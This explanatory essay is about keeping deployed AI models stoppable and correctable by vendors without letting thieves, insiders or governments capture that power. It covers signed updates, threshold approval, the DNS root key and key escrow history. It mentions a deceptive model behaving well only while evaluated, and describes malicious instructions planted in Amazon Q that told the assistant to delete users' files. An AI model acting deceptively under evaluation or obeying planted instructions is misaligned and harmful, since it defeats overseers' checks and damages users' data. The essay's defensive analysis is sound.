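# Keeping deployed AI correctable by its vendor without letting others capture it

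## What a vendor can stop or change after an AI system is deployed

An AI model like those behind Claude, GPT or Gemini is mostly a very large file of numbers. Training sets these numbers, called weights or parameters, and they determine what the model produces from a given input. Anyone who has the file and enough suitable computers can run the model. In a 2024 report on securing weights, the research organisation RAND called them "the crown jewels of an AI developer's work".

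*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives several reasons why the tests companies run before releasing a model miss problems. A test cannot reproduce every interaction with other software and organisations. A deceptive model might behave well while it can tell that someone is evaluating it. Users also keep finding ways to get more out of a model after release, for instance by connecting it to outside tools. The vendor, meaning the company that trained the model, therefore has good reason to keep a power of correction, meaning the ability to stop, restrict, roll back or replace a deployed system that turns out to be faulty or dangerous.

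Anyone who controls this power can use it. A thief, an intruder, a disloyal employee or a government with a legal order may want it for their own purposes, and capture occurs when one of them gains control of it. A vendor can remove this danger by keeping no power over the system, but a faulty system then keeps running until its operator, the organisation that runs or uses it, decides to stop it.

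### Where the model runs

A vendor's power over a deployed model depends first on whose computers hold the weights. In hosted deployment, the vendor keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers send requests over the internet through an app or an API, an interface that lets other companies' software call the model. Stopping such a model is easy. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told Hall (2026) in *What even is an AI kill switch?*. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the removal of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer on the day the directive arrived. Without stopping the model, a hosting vendor can also monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke one customer's access or update the safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026)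 lists all four controls as lost for any downloaded copy.

The vendor is often not the only party that can stop a deployed model. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in memory, notes that models are served partly on rented chips and in shared data centres. The owner of those machines can also turn them off. More generally, *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026) explains that a stop can act on chips, on a network or on software, and that the party with technical control at each level may not be the developer.

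Some customers want the model on their own premises. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes a product that customers host, control and manage themselves, without needing a connection to Google Cloud. Gemini models run on it, and SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* names Singapore's Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies and the Japanese company KDDI among the early adopters of Gemini on customers' sites. A vendor that wants to correct a model on an air-gapped system has to send the customer a replacement and rely on the customer to install it. For example, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California records unrebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" Claude on US military systems.

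A vendor can sometimes still reach a system that runs on-site. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* also offers a connected version, in which Gemini runs on Google-managed hardware inside the customer's data centre. This version may have a control channel, which is any route by which someone outside a system can stop or change it. The contract and the configuration determine how far that channel reaches.

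Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which introduced two such models, states that determined attackers could retrain them for harm and that OpenAI would then be unable to add safeguards or revoke access. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of release one-directional, because a vendor can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The vendor can still publish a fix, but it reaches only those who choose to install it, and the vendor no longer sees who runs the model or for what. Even well-meaning operators can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by training it further on harmless data. The framework adds, however, that the largest models take so much hardware and expertise to run and retrain that deliberate misuse of them is concentrated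 among well-resourced groups.

Open release has the advantage of leaving the vendor with no off switch for anyone to capture. If an operator runs a downloaded model on its own machines, a government cannot shut it down by ordering the vendor to turn it off.

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | Who can change it | Who could seize control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the vendor | The vendor; the owner of any rented machines | The vendor | Anyone who takes over the vendor's systems or staff accounts; a government that orders the vendor to act |
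| Customer's site, isolated | The operator | The operator, usually with a new version from the vendor | Anyone who takes over the operator's network; anyone who tampers with a new version before delivery |
| Customer's site, connected | The operator; the vendor, as far as the connection allows | Both, within the same limits | Anyone who takes over either party or the connection between them |
| Open weights | Each holder, for its own copy | Each holder, for its own copy | Nobody can seize every copy; an intruder can seize one operator's |

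### Reading, stopping and changing

Someone with some control over a deployed AI system may be able to read the data passing through it, stop it, or change it. People often call any of these powers "access" or a "backdoor", which obscures the differences between them. A designer can grant one without the others, and someone who captures the system gains something different from each.

Vendors that host a model can usually read some of what users type and what the model answers. Anthropic, for example, required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could study attempts to get around the model's safeguards. A thief could use this access to steal secrets, and a government could use it for surveillance. Reading doesn't change how the system behaves, so the people being watched may never find out.

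The ability to stop a deployed model gives an attacker no secrets, but it lets them disrupt the operator's work or threaten to. The threat may be more valuable, because an operator whose hospital or warehouse depends on the model will concede a lot to keep it running. O'Brien and colleagues thought that in some industries a shutdown could kill people or do serious economic damage. But everybody notices a stop, and an operator with a fallback can limit the harm. Feldgoise and colleagues expect broader shutdowns to cause more collateral damage, and contrast cutting the power to a single chip with cutting it to a whole data centre.

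The power to change a system is the worst of the three to lose. Whoever can install new weights or software can make the system stop, and can often make it send data out, so this power tends to include the other two. Unlike them, it also allows someone to make the system serve somebody else while it appears to work normally. An altered model might slant its advice on one subject and answer normally on the rest, and an operator who tried a handful of everyday questions would probably see nothing wrong.

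If someone steals a model's weights, the thief has a copy and the original keeps running under its owner. *CloakLM* notes that the thief could then serve or retrain the model at little cost, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) stresses the danger that the thief could strip out its safeguards and pass it on. The vendor can still stop its own copy but can do nothing about the stolen one, much as if it had been forced to release the weights openly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares the risks to those of open-weight models, but potentially without any of the mitigations. As of December 2025, there was no publicly confirmed case of such theft.

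Distinguishing between these powers also helps in weighing evidence. Much of the history on this subject comes from the long argument over encryption and police access, which concerns the power to read data. That argument applies only partly to a switch that can do nothing but stop a system. A stolen decryption key may expose years of stored messages, whereas a stolen stop command lets the thief shut down a service that its owner may be able to restore.

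### Corrections, and the two ways they go wrong

In 2023 O'Brien and colleagues sorted the corrections available to a hosting vendor into five types:

- User restrictions: blocking particular people or groups, or keeping access only for an approved list.
- Rate limits: capping the number of prompts, of calls to outside software, of end users, or of applications built on the model.
- Feature limits: shortening the text a model can take into account at once, filtering its outputs, withdrawing customers' ability to retrain it, or restricting how far it acts on its own.
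- Use-case limits: banning high-stakes applications, offering narrower versions of the model, or cutting off its use of tools such as web browsing.
- Shutdown: pulling the model from the market, powering off the machines, deleting it, or barring its return until an independent review approves.

Most of the measures O'Brien and colleagues describe are milder than a kill switch, because they wanted vendors to have options that would not break every customer's product. In one of their hypothetical cases, a company raises its cap on prompts per hour, and outsiders use the extra capacity to run a destabilisation campaign against a small country's government. The company restores the old cap for everyone except approved customers with safety-critical uses, such as emergency services. In another case, attackers use a different firm's leaked model to break through the company's filters. The company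 considers exempting approved customers when it stops service, but decides against it because the attackers could hack into those customers' accounts and continue from there.

The milder corrections also require more information than a shutdown. A vendor needs to know who its customers are and what they do to ban a use, and it needs software that reads outputs to filter them. Limiting a vendor's power to read therefore removes some of its milder options and makes it more likely to resort to a shutdown.

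O'Brien and colleagues limited their proposals to models that the vendor still controls access to, and called them largely unenforceable for open-source models. Even a vendor with full control may hesitate to shut a model down. Vermeer told Hall that companies have incentives not to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown would hurt them competitively and operationally. Microsoft did withdraw its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but hardly anyone had come to depend on either.

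Any design has to guard against two errors. A legitimate stop or patch may fail because of this kind of hesitation, or because the network is down, the person with the authority is unreachable, the operator refuses the update, or nobody noticed the fault. An illegitimate stop or patch may also succeed. Measures that make one error less likely tend to make the other more likely. If any of ten employees can halt a model alone, a halt will rarely come too late, but bribing or deceiving one of them is enough to cause an illegitimate one. Requiring all ten to agree makes an illegitimate halt very unlikely, but lets one unreachable employee block a legitimate one.

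Whether a failed stop or a false stop is worse depends on the system. A failed stop is worse when a model is helping someone build a weapon, but a false stop may be worse when a model helps run a power grid. Industry has long used emergency shutdowns, and O'Brien and colleagues cite nuclear reactors, stock exchanges and lifts as examples. An attacker has to be in a lift to press its stop button, but a vendor's stop for a system on a customer's site works remotely, so an attacker might be able to trigger it remotely too.

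A command is "illegitimate" here if the person giving it has no right to give it. A vendor's own safety team can order a stop in good faith and be mistaken about the danger without the command being illegitimate. Better monitoring of the model may reduce such mistakes, but it doesn't address illegitimate commands.

### How outsiders and insiders capture the power

In theft, someone copies a secret, such as the weights or the key that authorises commands, and uses it elsewhere. The owner still has the original and may not notice for months. An intruder breaks into the machines that issue commands and works from inside them. In insider abuse, someone who already has permission to use the system uses it for a purpose the employer never approved. In legal compulsion, a government orders the vendor to act and the usual staff follow the usual procedure, so there may be no wrongdoer in the company.

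Security controls help most against thieves, intruders and insiders. Better-guarded servers hinder the first two, and requiring a second person's approval hinders insiders. These controls help less against a legal order to the company, because the order binds everyone whose approval the procedure requires. Legal orders also make it harder to distinguish correction from capture. People may disagree about which of these a lawful order to halt a dangerous model is, and no technical check can settle the disagreement.

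It is only partly known how well AI companies guard against the other routes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to securing their weights against cybercrime groups and insiders, others have made no public commitment, and current protection may be too weak against sophisticated attackers. *AI Security Priorities* counts defending weights against the most capable adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security.

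### Hashes, keys and signatures

Most technical defences of a control channel use a few cryptographic tools. One is the hash, a short fingerprint that a standard calculation produces from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives a completely different one, and with a sound method nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. An operator who knows the correct hash of a model's weights can therefore detect any alteration, although the hash alone does not show who made the file.

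A key pair consists of two mathematically linked numbers: a private key that its owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. It is secure only as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public one. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the private key can decrypt. To create a digital signature, the signer's software computes the hash of a file and combines it with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the result. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this file. It does not show whether the file is safe or whether the signer acted freely.

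The vendor signs updates with a private key, called a signing key, and a system built to accept any correctly signed update will accept one from whoever controls that key. Vendors can keep the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores the key and signs internally, so the key need never leave in readable form. This protects strongly against theft of the key. It protects less well against an intruder or insider who can send the module a request, because the module will sign a malicious update just as it would a good one. It does not protect against a government that orders the vendor to sign an update.

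## Signed updates and approval by several key holders

Signing is one step in releasing an update. Programmers write code or train weights, and a build system turns these into a package that customers can install. The vendor signs the package with its signing key and puts it in a repository, a server that lists and stores releases. The operator runs a program called an update client, which downloads the package, checks the signature and installs it. An attacker's gains depend on which of these stages they break into.

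### From build to installation

If someone alters the source code, the vendor's own staff will build, sign and deliver the altered version, although other programmers may notice the change when they read the code. If an attacker tampers with the build system instead, those programmers won't find the change in the source code, because the source code is unchanged.

Intruders compromised SolarWinds, whose Orion software manages computer networks for companies and government agencies. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report from the US Congress's audit office, attributes the attack to the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service. According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the intruders had access for at least nine months before they practised inserting code in October 2019. They then added malicious code to the Orion releases of March to June 2020 without modifying the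 source repository. SolarWinds signed and shipped these releases as usual, and up to 18,000 customers downloaded one.

SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of these customers. Some of the others had never installed the download, and some ran it on servers with no internet connection, where the malicious code could not contact the attackers. CSIS's *Lessons Learned from a Cyberattack* gives a White House count of nine federal agencies and about 100 private organisations. SolarWinds learned of the problem only in December 2020, from the security company FireEye.

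SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, with different credentials for each, and compares the results. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to make the same change in all three. The comparison would not reveal a malicious change to the source code, since all three builds start from it.

An attacker who reaches the signing stage can skip the build and sign their own package. In *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) treat the ability to get any file signed as equivalent to possessing the key, because an update client cannot distinguish between the two cases. In 2008 an intruder at Red Hat, which publishes a version of the Linux operating system, signed several malicious copies of a widely used remote-login program. Red Hat believed the key itself was safe because custom hardware protected it, but the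 company had no secure way to make customers' machines reject the signed malicious files. Around the same time, intruders broke into the signing server of Fedora, a related project. Fedora sent out a replacement key in a package signed with the old, possibly stolen one.

Signing updates limits what an attacker can do by controlling the repository or the network, because an altered package fails the signature check. But an old package still passes, so if the client checks only the signature, an attacker can return a machine to a version with a known flaw, or keep it there by hiding every newer release. An operator's system could therefore keep running a faulty model after the vendor has released a correction, while its update client reports that everything is current. Samuel and colleagues found that none of the update systems they examined used signed files to show that update information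 was recent.

### The Update Framework

Samuel and colleagues responded with a design called The Update Framework, whose purpose is to keep clients safe even when an attacker has some of the vendor's keys. It divides the signing among four roles:

- Targets: signs the list of files that clients may install, with the hash and size of each.
- Snapshot: signs a list of the latest versions of all the targets lists, of which a large project may have thousands. This prevents an attacker from combining parts of different releases.
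- Timestamp: signs a short statement of which snapshot is newest, and signs it again at frequent intervals.
- Root: signs the list of keys that clients should accept for each role, including its own.

Every signed list carries a version number and an expiry date. The client first updates its root list, then fetches the timestamp, the snapshot, the targets list and finally the update itself. For each list, it checks that enough of the right keys signed it, that the version number has not gone down and that the expiry date has not passed. The version check makes the client reject an older list. If a server keeps sending the current list, the client accepts it until it expires, then reports a possible "freeze attack", in which someone is withholding updates.

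The timestamp role signs so often that a computer has to do it automatically, with a key that stays online. Intruders are more likely to get this key than one kept offline, so the design gives it little power. Someone who captures it can hide new releases until another list expires but cannot install anything. Samuel and colleagues find that to install malicious software, an attacker needs either the root role or all three of the timestamp, snapshot and targets roles. They add that some projects will automate both timestamp and snapshot signing and guard those keys less carefully. In such a project, almost all the protection depends on the targets keys.

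The Update Framework's specification therefore requires vendors to guard the root keys closely and advises keeping them offline. To replace them, the vendor publishes a new root list signed by enough of the old key holders and enough of the new ones. If the old list required two signatures and the new one requires three, the client checks for at least two from the old set and three from the new. A machine that has been switched off for years can reach the current keys by checking every intermediate list in order. This works only while attackers hold fewer root keys than the required number. Once they hold that many, the specification advises assuming that they have taken over the affected machines, and calls safe recovery nearly impossible.

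Short expiry dates expose a freeze sooner, but they also require the vendor to keep signing on time. Samuel and colleagues suggest that the timestamp last at least a day or two if the servers that copy the repository synchronise daily, and that the root list last perhaps several years, so that its holders rarely have to take their keys out of storage. Expiry dates rely on the client's clock, so an attacker who can set the clock back can make an expired list look valid. At an isolated site, staff would have to carry in fresh timestamps by hand even when there was no new model to install.

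The framework can't force an update through, because someone who controls the network can always block downloads. The specification guarantees only that the client will detect this, and leaves the application to decide what happens next. If an AI system keeps running without fresh updates, an attacker can prevent a correction by cutting the connection, but if it shuts down, the attacker can stop it the same way.

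Samuel and colleagues also assumed that the vendor's internal development processes were secure. Their design would have done little to protect SolarWinds' customers, because the malicious code was already in the package when SolarWinds signed it.

### How many holders should have to agree

The root and targets roles can each use threshold approval, which requires at least *k* of *n* key holders to sign a command before it is valid. Samuel and colleagues think even a small project can require two signatures out of two, provided that it stores the keys on separate systems under different passwords. Keys stored together offer no more security than a single key.

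To see how the choice of *k* matters, suppose there are five key holders. When someone wants to issue a command, each holder has, independently of the others, a 5% chance of being under an attacker's control and a 10% chance of being unreachable. These percentages are invented. Samuel and colleagues say that nobody can clearly quantify the risk to a real key.

Under a 3-of-5 rule, an attacker needs at least three captured holders. There are ten ways to choose three people from five, so the chance of exactly three is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.113%. Adding the much smaller chances of four and five gives about 0.12%. A legitimate command fails if at least three holders are unreachable, and the same calculation with 10% in place of 5% gives 0.86%. The other rules work out as follows:

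| Approvals needed, out of five | Chance that an attacker can issue a command | Chance that a legitimate command fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.046% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

The last column is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that a captured holder still approves legitimate commands. An attacker who wants to block a correction would make a captured holder refuse. Each holder is then available only 85.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.90), and the chance of failure under the 3-of-5 rule rises from 0.86% to 2.4%.

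Samuel and colleagues propose setting each role's signature threshold according to the damage an attacker could do by capturing that role. They recommend several signatures for root and targets and consider one sufficient for timestamp and, usually, for snapshot. They were writing about ordinary software, but their reasoning also applies to stopping and changing an AI system. Losing the power to change the system to an attacker is worse than losing the power to stop it, and the vendor can usually wait a few days to collect signatures for a new version, so a high threshold suits changes. A stop may be more urgent, and a false one is easy to notice, which favours a lower threshold.

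A low threshold can still require more than one approval. With the invented figures, a 1-of-5 rule would give an attacker more than a one-in-five chance of being able to shut the system down, which a hospital that depended on the model could hardly accept. A 2-of-5 rule would cut that chance to 2.3%, and legitimate stops would still almost never fail.

All of these figures depend on the holders being independent, and a single court order can remove that independence. If the five holders work for one company, an order to the company reaches all of them. The order that the FBI sought against Apple in 2016 would have reached the staff who could sign iPhone software in this way. If there is a 2% chance of a single order that binds three of the five, the chance of a compelled or otherwise wrongful approval under the 3-of-5 rule rises from 0.12% to about 2.1%, roughly eighteen times as high. Adding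 two more employees as key holders would not help, because the order could name them too.

Key holders in different organisations and countries are harder for one government to compel. A shared technical flaw can also defeat the requirement for several approvals, for instance if the same faulty software generated everyone's keys. Samuel and colleagues therefore recommend using several kinds of key and several programs to generate them.

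### The internet's root key

The internet's Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of computers, has relied on approval by dispersed key holders for more than a decade. Digital signatures protect its answers against forgery, and the chain of signatures leads to one root key, which the nonprofit ICANN manages.

Tamper-resistant devices hold the key at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), written by an outside participant, explains that the devices never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering. According to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, a device needs three of its seven smart cards to operate, and people outside ICANN's staff hold the cards. The organisers try to bring at least four holders, in case one cannot take part. One employee follows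 a written script while another records any departure from it. Two more open the safes, one holding the devices and the other the credentials that activate them. An outside auditor also attends.

The group normally meets every three months and produces enough signatures for the next three. The root key then goes back into the safe. The signatures allow the organisation responsible for the root zone, the list at the top of the naming system, to do its daily signing with a lesser key.

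In 2020 the organisers twice had trouble holding a ceremony on time. Early in the year a jammed safe delayed a ceremony for the first time in ten years. The Register (2020) reported that a locksmith spent two full working days drilling out the lock. Then the pandemic stopped the card holders from travelling. Domain Incite lists those assigned to El Segundo as living in Mauritius, Spain, Russia, Tanzania, Uruguay and on the US east coast. The same travel restrictions affected nearly all of them, so their absences were not independent.

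According to ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020), computers that check DNS signatures would have begun rejecting DNS answers in July 2020 if no ceremony had been held, and ICANN expected widespread failures across the internet. Its board approved a series of fallbacks. The organisers would first try to hold the ceremony as usual, then with only the card holders who lived in the United States, and then with only staff from the Los Angeles area. If none of these was possible, ICANN would suspend signing and ask network operators around the world to stop checking signatures.

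In the end, ICANN ran the ceremony with its Los Angeles staff. Four card holders sent their credentials in tamper-evident bags to four different employees and followed the ceremony by video. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* describes a plan to have seven people on site and to produce nine months of signatures instead of three, so that nobody would have to meet again that year.

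The plan kept the naming system working, but temporarily gave up much of the protection the three-card rule was meant to provide. ICANN had dispersed the holders to make collusion harder, but employees of a single organisation in one metropolitan area now had enough cards to operate the key. Its board recognised that this might weaken trust, and relied on the auditor, a live stream and published recordings to compensate. From the start, the facilities had allowed for staff-only ceremonies in a disaster. Any vendor that disperses its key holders will probably want a similar emergency provision, and whoever can invoke it, or order the vendor to invoke it, can operate the key without the absent holders. Both of ICANN's sites are also in the United States, so US authorities could order access to the devices even when they could not compel a card holder in Uruguay.

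Replacing the root key takes even longer than assembling people to use it. ICANN needed a new key because it changed to a new type of device. It began introducing the key in 2024 and published it on 11 January 2025. DNS resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, have to see a new key for 30 days before they trust it automatically. In July 2026 ICANN said that more than 95% of the resolvers that report such data had adopted the new key. ICANN switched to it on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's announcement that the switch went as planned and that ICANN was looking into reports of affected systems. ICANN intends to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

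The slow schedule gives millions of machines under different owners time to adapt. A vendor whose key had just been stolen could not wait 21 months between publishing a replacement and using it. It would need a procedure like The Update Framework's root lists, and would have to test it in advance.

### When the channel works and the damage comes anyway

Many control channels also carry direct commands, which may not need a signature from a well-guarded key. Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network provides internet access across Europe. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, intruders entered the network's management system through a misconfigured remote-access device. They sent genuine management commands to many home modems at once, erasing data the modems needed to connect. Viasat reported in March 2022 that the attack had cut off several thousand customers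 in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe, and that it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems to distributors. The manufacturer Enercon also lost its remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines, although they kept generating power.

The modems carried out the commands because they came from the part of the network that Viasat's own staff used. Strict rules for signing software offer little protection if an administrator's console can disable the same machines without a signed update. Disabling a machine can also be hard to reverse. The commands did no permanent damage to the hardware, but for many customers the quickest remedy was a new modem.

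CrowdStrike caused a larger outage with no attacker involved. The company's security software runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer, and it receives frequent updates describing new threats. On 19 July 2024, one of these updates made the software look for a 21st item of data where only 20 existed. A bug in the company's checking program had let the update through. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed by then. Many crashed again at each restart before they could download the repair, so staff had to fix them by hand.

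Threshold approval would probably not have prevented this, because five honest key holders who trusted the checking program would have signed the file. Sending an update to a small group of machines first is a better defence against such mistakes, and CrowdStrike adopted it for these files after the outage. It would also have limited the harm at Viasat, if the modems or the network had enforced a delay that the intruders could not switch off. However, it also delays urgent corrections, so most machines would run a faulty model for longer.

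### Signing AI models

Software publishers have signed their packages for decades, but common tools for signing AI models are recent. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025 and a specification of the signature format that June. Because a large model usually consists of many files, the tool hashes each one and signs the list of hashes, so a change to any file makes the signature check fail. The signer can use an ordinary private key or a short-lived certificate linked to an account. If the signer uses a certificate, the tool also records the signature in a public log. NVIDIA began signing the models it publishes in its catalogue in March 2025.

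For an operator that runs a model on its own premises, such a signature confirms that the vendor released the weights, but not that they are the latest version. The signature on a withdrawn model can remain valid, so the operator still needs something like The Update Framework's version numbers and expiry dates to detect the withdrawal. A signature also does not show whether someone tampered with the training data before the vendor signed, which would be the AI equivalent of the SolarWinds attack.

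The weights are also only part of what an operator installs. In July 2025 someone used an access token with excessive permissions to add malicious instructions to Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant for programmers. Amazon then distributed the instructions, which directed the assistant to delete users' files and cloud resources, in an official release. According to Amazon's security bulletin, a syntax error prevented the code from running, and the company withdrew the release. The attacker didn't change the model's weights, so a signature on them would have remained valid. To detect such tampering after release, an operator needs a signature that also covers the instructions and software around the model. Even that would not have helped here, because the malicious text was already in the version Amazon published.

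## Key escrow and the case against it

In 1993 the US government proposed key escrow for telephones, in which a third party keeps a copy of a decryption key so that authorities can obtain it later. The government abandoned the proposal around 2000. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the chipmaker NVIDIA cites that failure as a reason not to build remote off switches into AI chips.

### How the Clipper chip worked

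In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted calls on an ordinary telephone. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, as Matt Blaze recalled in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, hurriedly designed a replacement, called Clipper, for the device's encryption chip. The government persuaded AT&T to use Clipper and agreed to buy many of the new devices. Monteiro (2026), in *Security Is Not Enough*, puts the Justice Department's purchases alone at 9,000, for about $1,000 each. Nobody else had to buy one, but companies could export Clipper products freely. To sell other strong encryption abroad, they needed an arms-export licence that they had little hope of getting.

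Clipper used three kinds of key. A session key, new for each call, encrypted the conversation. Each chip had its own permanent unit key, and all chips shared a family key. The government split a copy of every unit key into two shares, one held by the standards agency NIST and the other by a division of the Treasury. Neither agency could work out the unit key from its own share, but combining the corresponding bits of both shares produced it.

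Before two chips could communicate, they exchanged a Law Enforcement Access Field of 128 bits. It contained the chip's serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits) and a checksum, a short number for detecting errors or tampering (16 bits). The family key encrypted the whole field. An authorised wiretap would then have four steps:

1. The police record the encrypted call and its access field.
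2. They decrypt the field with the family key, which gives them the serial number and the still-encrypted session key.
3. They send the serial number to both escrow agencies, and each returns its share of the unit key.
4. They combine the shares, decrypt the session key and use it to decrypt the call.

The same unit key would also decrypt every other call from that chip whose access field the police had recorded, so only the rules on using the key could limit which calls they read.

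### Blaze's finding and the end of Clipper

To prevent people from escaping wiretaps by using the chip's strong cipher without the access field, each chip would not decrypt a call until it received a valid field. But the receiving chip did not have the other chip's unit key, so it could not verify that the field held a genuine copy of the session key. It had to rely on the checksum, which had only 65,536 possible values. Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, experimented with a sample card from the NSA and showed in 1994 that this was so few that a user could find a false field that the other chip would accept but investigators could not use.

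This flaw let users escape the government's access, but it didn't expose anyone's calls. Monteiro notes that nobody found a flaw in Clipper that did. NIST (1994) replied that the design had met its basic objective of secure communication that police could tap with lawful authority. Blaze himself later called the failures comparatively minor and fixable, according to the National Academies' workshop record, *Exploring Encryption and Potential Mechanisms for Authorized Government Access to Plaintext* (2016).

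Clipper failed mainly for other reasons. It required special hardware at a time when software could encrypt at almost no cost. US companies expected foreign customers to refuse a product that let Washington, but not their own governments, decrypt their communications. More than 50,000 people signed a petition against it. The government tried a software version and looked for allies abroad, but only France and Britain supported the plan in the OECD. Blaze thinks escrow would have failed even with a more robust chip, partly because the growing database of keys would have been an attractive target for eavesdroppers.

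### What the critics argued in 1997 and 2015

Eleven specialists, including Blaze, made a more general case against key escrow in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997). According to the paper, any design that satisfied the police would have to work worldwide and without the user's knowledge, cover phone calls as well as stored files, and deliver keys within two hours at any time of day. When the FBI and the British prime minister renewed the demand, all eleven wrote *Keys under doormats* with four new co-authors (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). *Keys under doormats* uses the broader term "exceptional access" to mean a built-in way for authorities to read data that encryption otherwise protects.

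Both papers object that such access would undo forward secrecy. With forward secrecy, two devices create a key for each conversation and delete it afterwards, so someone who records the encrypted conversation and later steals the devices' other keys still can't read it. Escrow requires someone to keep the means of decryption for as long as the police might want it, so a thief might steal it. By 2015 internet companies were adopting forward secrecy as good practice, and the authors described mandatory access as a U-turn from this.

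They also expected escrow to make systems much more complicated. For each request, an escrow centre would have to verify the officer, the court order, the target and the period covered, then find the right key, send it securely and record what it had done. More than 17,000 police forces in the United States alone might send requests. The 1997 paper argues that centres with two hours to answer would inevitably make mistakes and be more vulnerable to fraudulent requests. The 2015 paper adds that hundreds of thousands of software developers would have to build and test the access features, and that secrecy about their use would make testing harder.

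The third objection is that a store of keys attracts attackers. Splitting each key between agencies helps, but somebody still has to reassemble it quickly, and the system that does this becomes a target. "Keys Under Doormats" (2015) argued that the police's need for speed made it impractical to keep the keys offline or divide them among several holders, as engineers normally would with such valuable secrets. It cited the Chinese agents who had broken into Google's database of surveillance targets. Intruders have also exploited the narrower wiretap features in telephone networks, both in Athens and in the Salt Typhoon campaign.

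The 2015 paper suggests that jurisdiction may be the greatest obstacle. If people in China use a British developer's messaging app, the developer might have to give Chinese police access. A company that can decrypt for one government will find it hard to refuse another. Patrick Ball, who has worked with human rights groups at risk of persecution, told the 2016 workshop that he "would be delighted to say 'I don't have the keys'" to a foreign government.

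These arguments are predictions, since nobody has run escrow on the scale critics feared. There is some evidence for the claim about complexity. The 1997 paper reported that reviewers had found weaknesses in most escrow designs proposed until then, including those from the NSA, which the paper described as possibly the most advanced cryptographic organisation in the world.

### The case for access

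James Comey, then director of the FBI, complained in 2014 that investigators with valid court orders increasingly could not read the evidence. Richard Littlehale, who argued the police's side at the 2016 workshop, said that encryption typically delayed investigations rather than stopping them completely, while victims suffered for longer and other cases lost resources. He accepted that sophisticated criminals would evade any scheme, but asked the participants not to underestimate the misery caused by criminals who are "dumb" or "smart but lazy". He also asked why people consider some companies secure even though they can read their customers' data, while others insist that only having no access is safe enough.

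It is unclear from the available figures how much encryption has hindered the police. In 1992 an FBI unit wrongly predicted that encryption and other new technology would leave at most 40% of wiretaps intelligible within three years. Blaze cites a government report that investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and that it never prevented them from getting the evidence. But that was before Apple, Google and WhatsApp made strong encryption a default. The FBI later said it could not open about 7,500 phones, then revised the figure to between 1,000 and 2,000.

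Some computer scientists have tried to meet the police's needs without the dangers described in 1997. At the workshop, Butler Lampson proposed releasing a key only when a minimum number of escrow agents approved. He thought this would add little risk compared with the insecurity of existing computers. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, replied that the agents' systems would almost certainly share some software, and that intruders would break in through it. Other participants mentioned the internet's root key as a working example, but gathering its key holders in person would be far too slow and expensive for a service that had to answer every wiretap order.

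In 2018 Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, proposed that each phone encrypt its own passcode so that only the manufacturer could decrypt it, and store the result on the phone. Police with a warrant would seize the phone, read the encrypted passcode from its screen and ask the manufacturer to decrypt it. Unlocking the phone this way would put it into a recovery mode from which it could never return to normal use. A thief who stole the manufacturer's key would still need each phone, which makes mass surveillance much harder but not impossible. When Lampson suggested in 2016 keeping escrowed keys on the device, another participant answered that some governments could seize phones in large numbers.

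Schneier, in *Ray Ozzie's Encryption Backdoor*, dismissed the proposal as essentially the old key escrow. He described a database holding a private key for every phone, whereas in Monteiro's account the passcodes stay on the phones. Schneier's main objection, which applies to either version, is that engineers know how to build such access but not how to ensure that only the right people use it. Eran Tromer, another cryptographer, soon found an example of this problem. The scheme did not check that the code on a seized phone's screen belonged to that phone, so a criminal could trick the police into obtaining the passcode to someone else's phone.

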